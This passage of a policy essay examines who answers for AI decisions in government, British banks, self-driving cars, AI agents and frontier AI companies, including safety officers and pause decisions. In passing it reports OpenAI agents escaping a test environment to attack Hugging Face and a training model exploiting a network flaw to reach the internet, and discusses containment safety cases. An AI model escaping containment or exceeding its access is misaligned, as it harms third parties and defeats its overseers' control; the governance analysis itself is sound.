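An overseer's manager decides how many cases the overseer gets and whether anyone acts on the overseer's objections, so responsibility has to extend above the overseer. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that when responsibility disappears in a public body that uses AI, the cause is how people designed the system and the organisation, not anything inherent in AI. They want clear lines of human accountability and staff who can verify that their systems are working.

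The US government has tried to create such a line. In March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days. A new administration replaced the instructions in April 2025 but kept the post. The officer coordinates and encourages the agency's use of AI and manages its risks. For "high-impact" systems, such as those that largely determine whether someone receives a benefit, the agency must, among other requirements, test the system in advance, monitor it, and provide human oversight. The agency must stop using any system that does not meet these requirements.

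The officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, but must explain in writing why meeting it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. They must also report the waiver to the budget office, review it every year, and publish a summary. This is real power, and it leaves a record that outsiders can question. However, the officer who grants these exemptions from the safeguards also has the job of getting the agency to use more AI.

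Many of the first chief AI officers also held another post, which the 2024 instructions allowed. Eric Hysen, for example, was also chief information officer at the Department of Homeland Security. Combining the jobs can give the officer a budget and staff that a new appointee might spend years trying to get. But the officer may also have to judge systems that their own department built, much as Roy Ranson had to judge his own bonuses at Equitable Life.

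In a January 2025 report on the department's use of AI, its inspector general credited the department with appointing a chief AI officer and issuing guidance, but found that it needed to do more to govern its AI properly, and made 20 recommendations. The audit shows that an agency can fill the post on time and still have most of the work of governing its AI to do. But one audit of a large department is not enough to judge the post, especially so soon after its creation.

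These officers depend on instructions that any administration can rewrite. Companies such as HSBC have even more freedom, since no general law required them to appoint a chief AI officer, and none sets the officer's duties.

### Who answers for AI in a British bank

British banks must assign their main activities to named senior managers under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR), even when they use AI. If a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan, the manager responsible for lending still answers for those decisions. The head of operations will usually answer for the technology and the chief risk officer for controlling its risks.

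In 2022 the regulators asked whether they should create a separate senior manager role for AI. Most firms that replied thought the existing rules were enough, and the regulators did not create the role. A good argument for this decision is that a head of AI could become a convenient person to blame for a loan model that the head of lending had demanded and profited from. The drawback is that without one, three managers can each assume that one of the others has checked the model.

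In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 84% of firms said that someone was accountable for their approach to AI. But 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because other companies had built it. The people accountable at these firms could end up in the position of Carlos Abarca, who accepted a supplier's assurances about TSB's new computer system and later paid a fine for it.

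The law requires a senior manager to take reasonable steps, but it is unclear which steps are reasonable when the manager cannot fully understand a model. Insisting on complete understanding would rule out much of modern AI. If a letter from the supplier were enough, the duty would mean very little. A reasonable standard might require the manager to know what the model is for, how the bank tested it on its own customers, what would make the bank switch it off, and who is watching for that.

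In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI in finance. It called on the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how much assurance senior managers need about AI that could harm customers. The FCA does not appear to have published it yet. Until it does, managers will have to infer the standard from the few cases about older technology.

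### The nominated individual for self-driving cars

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closer to correcting the problem seen in Tempe. Once a car has government authorisation to drive itself, the person in the driver's seat will generally be immune from prosecution for how it drives while the system is on, and the company behind the system will be responsible for the driving. The person will still have to take over when the car issues a proper request, and will remain responsible for things like insurance.

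This immunity would not have protected Vasquez, because she was testing a car still in development. It protects ordinary drivers from being treated as a backup for technology that a company has told them they can rely on.

Each company must also nominate an individual responsible for the information it gives the regulator. A company that withholds safety information or provides false information will commit a crime, and the nominated individual can also face prosecution. The penalties are heavier if the deception leads to a death or serious injury.

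The duty is narrow, which is its main strength. One person cannot guarantee that a car will never crash, but they can make sure that the company tells the regulator about the failures it knows of, provided they have access to the engineers and the test results. If the company gives the job to a junior compliance manager who receives a monthly summary, that manager will take the blame for omissions they had little power to prevent.

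The role of nominated individual is not yet in operation. The government plans to start the full system in the second half of 2027, after making more detailed regulations. The company's reporting duties will depend heavily on those regulations.

### An owner for every agent

AI agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision, make it harder for a person to approve each step. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a professor's correspondence at a rate of dozens of messages an hour. If she approves every reply, she might as well write them herself, but if she only reads a summary at the end of the month, the agent may already have revealed a confidential result to a journalist.

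One proposal is for the person responsible for an AI agent to set rules in advance, including when it must stop and ask her, and to revise them after examining what it did. She would then have to answer for the agent's actions even when she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions, though she would not necessarily be punished.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) puts more weight on supervising the agent while it works. Nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, and reviewing only the finished output does not reliably catch its mistakes. The two positions overlap, since the professor's rules also specify when the agent should call her. They differ over how far she can trust those rules to cover situations she did not foresee. Rules are probably enough for an AI secretary that mostly schedules meetings, but if an agent can move money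 or delete files, someone should approve the actions that cannot be undone.

Either approach needs a person who sets the limits and responds when the agent reaches them. Many companies now advise naming an owner for every agent, and it is easy to mistake this advice for law:

| Source | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Law, applying from December 2027 at the earliest | A competent overseer for each high-risk system, whether or not it is an agent |
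| PRA's principles on model risk | Regulator's expectations for certain banks since May 2024 | A senior manager responsible for the overall framework, and an owner for each model |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary guidance, January 2026 | Clear human responsibility for agents, with human approval at important points |
| Microsoft's identity software for agents | A product feature | A human "sponsor" who answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether the company still needs it |

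None of these is a general legal duty to name an owner for every agent. For example, an agent that sorts a company's invoices may not count as high-risk under the AI Act, in which case Article 26 would not apply to it.

Naming owners is still good practice. Employees will create agents, change jobs and forget about them, and an agent may keep its passwords long after its creator has left. An up-to-date register of owners lets a company find someone to ask when an agent misbehaves, and reassign the agent when that person leaves.

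Being named in the register gives the owner no control over the agent. Microsoft's software separates the sponsor from a technical owner, who can change the agent's settings. This division is reasonable if the sponsor can get the agent switched off quickly. The named owner also needs to know what the agent can do. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish between controlling which data an agent can read and controlling which actions it can take. A register that records only data access could show that an agent can read customer accounts but omit that it can close them.

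Companies will also be tempted to assign too many agents to one person. An owner with 200 agents and a 40-hour week has 12 minutes a week for each, assuming they have no other work. They can respond when someone reports a problem with an agent, but are unlikely to have noticed it first.

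## Named people in companies that build frontier AI

The owner of an AI agent can switch it off but usually has no influence over the underlying model, because another company trained that model. A few frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose models. If one of these companies releases a dangerous model, every organisation that uses it has to deal with the result.

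METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that twelve companies have published policies for managing the worst risks from frontier AI models. Each company wrote its own policy and can rewrite it, so the powers the policy gives people are less secure than those of, say, a bank's senior managers.

### Who recommends and who decides

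Anthropic comes closest to having a named responsible person. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is a member of staff. The officer implements the policy, ensures it has enough resources, approves decisions about developing and releasing models, reviews major contracts, and receives reports of violations.

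Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report on its models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then decide together whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. The board usually learns of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who elect some of the directors. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only when Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

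Since the officer has to approve these decisions, a refusal should block them. But the policy contains no procedure for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive, and no rule about who appoints or dismisses the officer. If the chief executive can replace the officer, they could get around a refusal by appointing someone who will approve the decision.

The policy does not name the officer either. Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, had taken over the role from another co-founder, Sam McCandlish. A co-founder is hard to push aside, which is an advantage. But a chief science officer also helps direct the research the policy is supposed to restrain, so Kaplan had to check plans he had helped make.

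Anthropic has some protection against a weak officer. Staff can report violations to an executive who does not work for the officer, and at least one director receives any complaint about the officer. At least 200 employees see the complete Risk Report. An outside firm checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but it does not judge whether the company's decisions were sound.

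Anthropic has also admitted on its website to breaking its own rules several times in the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late, and others left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It deserves credit for publishing them, but admitting to late tests is easier than admitting that a model should never have been released.

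OpenAI separates advice from decisions more sharply. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders examines test results, judges whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. That person also chooses the group's chair, appoints its members for one-year terms, and can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster".

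OpenAI's board can reverse their decision. Its Safety and Security Committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired the committee since 2024. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee would be able to halt a release even if the model met the company's own risk thresholds. On paper, this is probably the strongest power to stop a release at any frontier developer.

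Such power can be hard to use. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The dispute was about his candour rather than a particular model, but it is likely to make other directors wary of overruling a chief executive.

Google DeepMind relies on committees. Under its 2025 framework, bodies such as its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Meta's 2025 framework left the decision to a leadership team whose members it did not list. xAI wrote in 2025 that it intended to give each major danger, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, its own "risk owner". This resembles the British rules for bankers, except that xAI did not publicly name the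 owners and no regulator has to approve them.

| Role | Named publicly? | Reports to | Can halt a model? | Removable by | Tenure or vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | Not in the policy, but Jared Kaplan in a 2024 announcement | Not stated | Decides jointly with the chief executive | Not stated | At least two holders since 2023 |
| OpenAI: head of preparedness | Yes, most recently Dylan Scandinaro | Safety Systems unit, as of 2025 | No, contributes to the decision | Not stated | Three short tenures and a long gap |
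| OpenAI: Safety Advisory Group | Chair named in 2025 | Chief executive or delegate | No, recommends | Chief executive or delegate, at least by not reappointing | One-year terms |
| OpenAI: board safety committee | Yes, chaired by Zico Kolter | OpenAI Foundation's board | Yes | Not stated | Same chair since 2024 |
| Google DeepMind: AGI Safety Council | Leader named in 2025, co-founder Shane Legg | Not stated | Approves response plans | Not stated | Not stated |
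| Meta: leadership team | No | Not stated | Yes, by withholding approval | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI: risk owners | No | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

These companies publish far more about how they test models than about who could dismiss the people who judge the results.

### Three heads of preparedness

OpenAI's head of preparedness led the team that assessed whether new models could cause a catastrophe. The company has had three heads of preparedness since 2023, and none seems to have stayed a year. The first, Aleksander Madry, moved to other work in July 2024. The second, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down in the spring of 2025 and became an intern on a healthcare team, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had moved all governance of these risks to the Safety Advisory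 Group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal.

By December 2025 OpenAI was advertising the job again, at a base salary of $550,000 plus shares (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic to fill it in February 2026. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded his team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams. Scandinaro stayed at OpenAI to work on the risks of AI that improves itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, an Italian account of the report. Adnkronos adds that in the previous two years OpenAI had dissolved three other teams concerned with long-term risk.

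OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, quotes a spokesperson who said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate dangers, and the dispute is mainly over whether those leaders still form a team.

Dividing the work makes sense because an expert on viruses may know little about hacking. But someone has to consider dangers that combine the two, such as a model that could break into a laboratory's computers and order materials for a weapon. OpenAI says that person is now Jain, who had apparently been head of safety for only a few weeks.

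In July, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the previous head of safety's role. By August, Amelia Glaese was speaking to the press as vice-president of research and safety. If Jain reports to Glaese, as their titles suggest, the head of safety works for someone who is also responsible for delivering research. The US Navy separated those two responsibilities after the *Thresher* sank.

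OpenAI's heads of preparedness have had little time to learn the job before moving on. This turnover does not prove that safety was losing influence, because OpenAI was also struggling to keep senior people in other roles. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that the chief operating officer and the chief revenue officer left or announced that they were leaving.

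### What the law asks for

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on frontier models, would in its early form have made a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, sign a yearly certificate, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying. Signers could have gone to prison only if they knew the certificate was false, so start-up investors exaggerated when they objected that founders might be imprisoned for honest mistakes about a new technology. In August 2024 legislators nevertheless removed the threat of perjury, but kept a signed statement of compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost.

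Exactly a year later he approved SB 53, which does not require a signature from the developer. Large developers must publish a framework that covers their internal governance, among other things, but they do not have to name anyone in it. A company that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or about whether it follows its framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI takes in that much in about 13 minutes, based on ETV Bharat's August 2026 figure of about $40 billion in annual revenue.

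SB 53 does more for employees below the top level. It protects those who assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report it inside the company. Officers and directors must receive the internal reports at least every quarter. A safety officer whose manager ignores a warning therefore has another way to reach the board, and the manager cannot easily claim that the board already knew.

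New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a company that makes false statements can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

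Illinois, whose legislation on frontier models is SB 315, has gone further on checking what companies claim. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) singles it out among states with recent laws for requiring safety audits. An auditor could expose a false statement whether or not an individual had signed it. The likelihood depends on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor is allowed to see.

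The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest to the British system for bankers. Developers can sign the code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. It asks them to divide responsibility for the most serious risks into four jobs:

- **Oversight** belongs to a board committee or a similar body.
- **Ownership** belongs to executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research.
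- **Support and monitoring** belong to at least one executive who does not run that work, such as a chief risk officer.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone like the head of internal audit, with outside assessors where appropriate.

The third job would be hard to reconcile with a single executive in charge of both research and safety, although OpenAI could give it to someone else. The code does not require companies to publish any of the names. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of what the company has told regulators, assigns responsibility to two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC for California's law and OpenAI Ireland Limited for the European code. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks. The full version may name individuals. The summary, from May 2026, lists the head of preparedness among the officials who can propose changes to it, but by August it was unclear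 who, if anyone, held that post.

European regulators can fine a developer that gives them false information up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For OpenAI, 3% would be about $1.2 billion, which is much harder to ignore than California's $1 million. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Both companies must still follow the AI Act, but they can show compliance in other ways.

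In California, New York and Europe, the company pays these penalties, and no executive has to certify anything personally. Dropping the certification requirement may have done less harm than supporters of the requirement feared, since HealthSouth's executives signed false certificates despite the threat of prison. But a chief technology officer who had to sign every year would at least have had a reason to ask for the evidence.

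### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring worked and that someone fixed any problems, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

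The accord is voluntary and does not require companies to name an individual officer for any of this. Mondaq's commentary points out that it has no penalties, no supervising agency, no qualifications for auditors and no requirement to publish their findings. The accord also does not specify what the board committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem. The internal team is responsible for making sure problems get fixed, but the accord does not give it the power to stop a model until they are.

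The accord requires the people who check the controls to report to someone other than the executives whose products they check. That is more than some of the companies had promised publicly. The signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the accord's steps into law "over time".

On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report, until 1 February 2027. In an interview on 17 October Clayton raised the possibility of making companies report incidents, according to MeriTalk. He also rejected the idea that a company could escape responsibility because its AI had acted autonomously. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of systems that hack websites. He was talking about companies, and did not suggest naming anyone inside them.

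California moved faster, enacting laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors, Crowell & Moring reports. This begins to fill one of the accord's largest gaps. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would cover internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation. Private plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development. The accord commits its signatories to meet regularly and set standards, so their lawyers may now want to be present whenever safety officers from different companies meet.

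### Who stopped the training?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work they would normally have rushed to finish. These pauses are the best available test of whether anyone at a frontier developer can stop such work.

While OpenAI staff were trying out a model designed to work on difficult problems for long periods, it failed in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. The company suspended access to the model, added new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

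The later pauses followed a public embarrassment for OpenAI, whose agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on the latest models it intended to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. On 20 September a model in training exploited a flaw in the network's settings and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report of the company's own account. It also held back the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

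OpenAI presented these pauses as company decisions. Its framework gives final decisions to the chief executive or a delegate, so one of them presumably approved each pause. It is not publicly clear whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the pauses, whether the board's committee intervened, or whether anyone senior had wanted to continue.

Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Glaese told reporters staff would be unable to proceed with their training runs until the new requirements were met. This suggests that the company had made training conditional on a set standard, so nobody had to win an argument about each run. It also shows an advantage of putting one person in charge of both research and safety. Glaese could stop the research without persuading a separate head of research, although she would also have been the person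 under pressure to restart it.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached "Critical" capability, the level at which safeguards are required during development as well as before release. In August 2026 it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, but eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was still preparing the new framework. OpenAI had arguably missed its own deadline, and nobody outside the company could have made it pause the work.

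OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop its research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an instruction, IT之家 reports. The platform managers in the North Sea also had equipment that could stop production at once, but one of them took an hour to use it. The Control Room will be most useful if an engineer on a night shift can order a stop without first finding a manager.

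OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that safety concerns can stop a product launch, because the company gave up a release before the public was harmed. However, OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had commercial reasons to avoid another incident. Outsiders cannot tell whether a safety officer changed the decision or merely agreed with a chief executive who had already made it.

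The public record is also one-sided. Companies announce pauses, but they have no reason to announce that a safety officer objected and the launch went ahead. Five pauses in a year could mean that officers usually get their way, or that they lost fifty other arguments. (The fifty is invented, but no outsider could rule it out.)

Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Here too, the company described the decision as its own, and it is unclear what part its Responsible Scaling Officer played.

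The same officer's role in an earlier decision is easier to reconstruct. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this pledge with much narrower ones. It now promises to delay a highly capable model, roughly one that could automate AI research, only if it has a clear lead over its competitors or if all the competitors with such models have strong protections that Anthropic has yet to match. It remains free to pause at other times.

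Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful will set the pace. This concern is reasonable, and a pause by one company might achieve little, but the policy change weakened the officer's position. Under the old policy, an officer could point to missing safeguards and insist that the company had promised to stop. Now the officer usually has to argue that stopping is worthwhile, and the chief executive can reply that competitors will carry on.

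Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the safety officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. If the company followed this procedure in February, nobody overruled the safety officer, because the officer helped to propose the change. The officer may have found the argument persuasive. As a co-founder, the officer may also have been unlikely to see the company's interests very differently from the chief executive.

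### A safety case before a training run

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers prepare a safety case before a frontier training run. Two months later, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and from there to public release.

Safety cases normally concern whether a system is safe to deploy, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Before training, the system does not exist, so its developers can only forecast what it will be able to do, perhaps from smaller models, and argue that they could contain it if the forecast is wrong. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it trained at a smaller scale to gather evidence before its largest run.

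A reviewer would have to check the assumptions behind a safety case, such as one claiming that a model cannot reach the internet during training. The argument might be that OpenAI isolates each model and cuts the whole cluster off from the network, and the evidence might be that teams of its strongest existing models tried to get out and failed. Relying on that result means assuming that the new model will be no better at escaping than the models that tested the barriers. This assumption is weak because the purpose of the training run is to produce a better model, which is partly why OpenAI's other protections, such as continuous monitoring, matter.

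The executive in charge of the training run would be the obvious person to sign the safety case. That executive can obtain the evidence and change the plan, but also has the most to gain from approval, so someone else has to be able to reject the safety case. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. If "may" means the review is optional, the same leaders could write the safety case, accept it and start the run. The Ministry of Defence's team had similar freedom when it closed the remaining hazards on the Nimrod.

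The board's committee would be a better judge, since it can halt a release and its members do not work for Altman. It would need its own technical staff and authority over training as well as releases. It would also need to see the safety case early. If it received the safety case the day before a training run, rejecting it could leave thousands of expensive chips idle, so the committee would face strong pressure to approve.

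Offshore oil companies must satisfy a government regulator, but no American agency has equivalent power over AI training. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and for state laws until Congress acts. If those requirements included safety cases, Congress would have to decide who could reject one.

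### Insiders, outsiders and liability

Developers can argue that their own officers know the most and act the fastest, and they are right when it comes to stopping a training run that has already gone wrong. When a model escapes its restrictions during training, someone has to notice within minutes, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. Anthropic gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a Risk Report, which is reasonable for careful analysis but useless in an emergency.

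Critics reply that an officer whom the chief executive can dismiss is not a check on the chief executive. This objection is most convincing when the two disagree about a valuable launch and no emergency settles the argument. The officer can still resign and explain why, as Jan Leike did in 2024 when he left OpenAI's team for controlling future superhuman AI and accused the company of putting products before safety. Anthropic now promises not to use contracts that would stop departing staff from raising safety concerns. But an officer can resign only once, and the company then loses the person who was worried.

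A company could instead require its board to approve the officer's appointment and dismissal. The experience of data protection officers suggests that this would help only if managers also had to keep the officer informed. The board must also be independent, which Anthropic's Trust is an attempt to achieve. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a 2023 plan under which five trustees with no financial interest in the company would choose a majority of its directors within four years. A commenter on the post doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check in practice. One reason for doubt is that Anthropic's rules let a large enough majority of shareholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

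Others would focus less on officers and make the company pay for harm. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for strict liability, under which a developer would owe compensation even if it had been careful. This would give the whole company a reason to prevent accidents, and no chief executive could avoid it by appointing a compliant officer. Its main weakness is that a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. To address this, Weil would require insurance and impose extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. Courts would have to estimate how much worse those cases could have been, which seems difficult but not impossible.

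A third proposal is to put outside evaluators inside the companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see a model during training without depending on the developer for their careers. They would resemble the FAA's inspectors at Boeing, except that the FAA has legal authority to refuse a certificate.

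Evaluators who are there by invitation can still lose their access. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports offer a partial solution. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the individuals doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Requiring the Trust's approval for dismissals as well would make it harder for the company to remove an embedded evaluator who objected to a training run, but the evaluator would still need someone with the power to stop the run.
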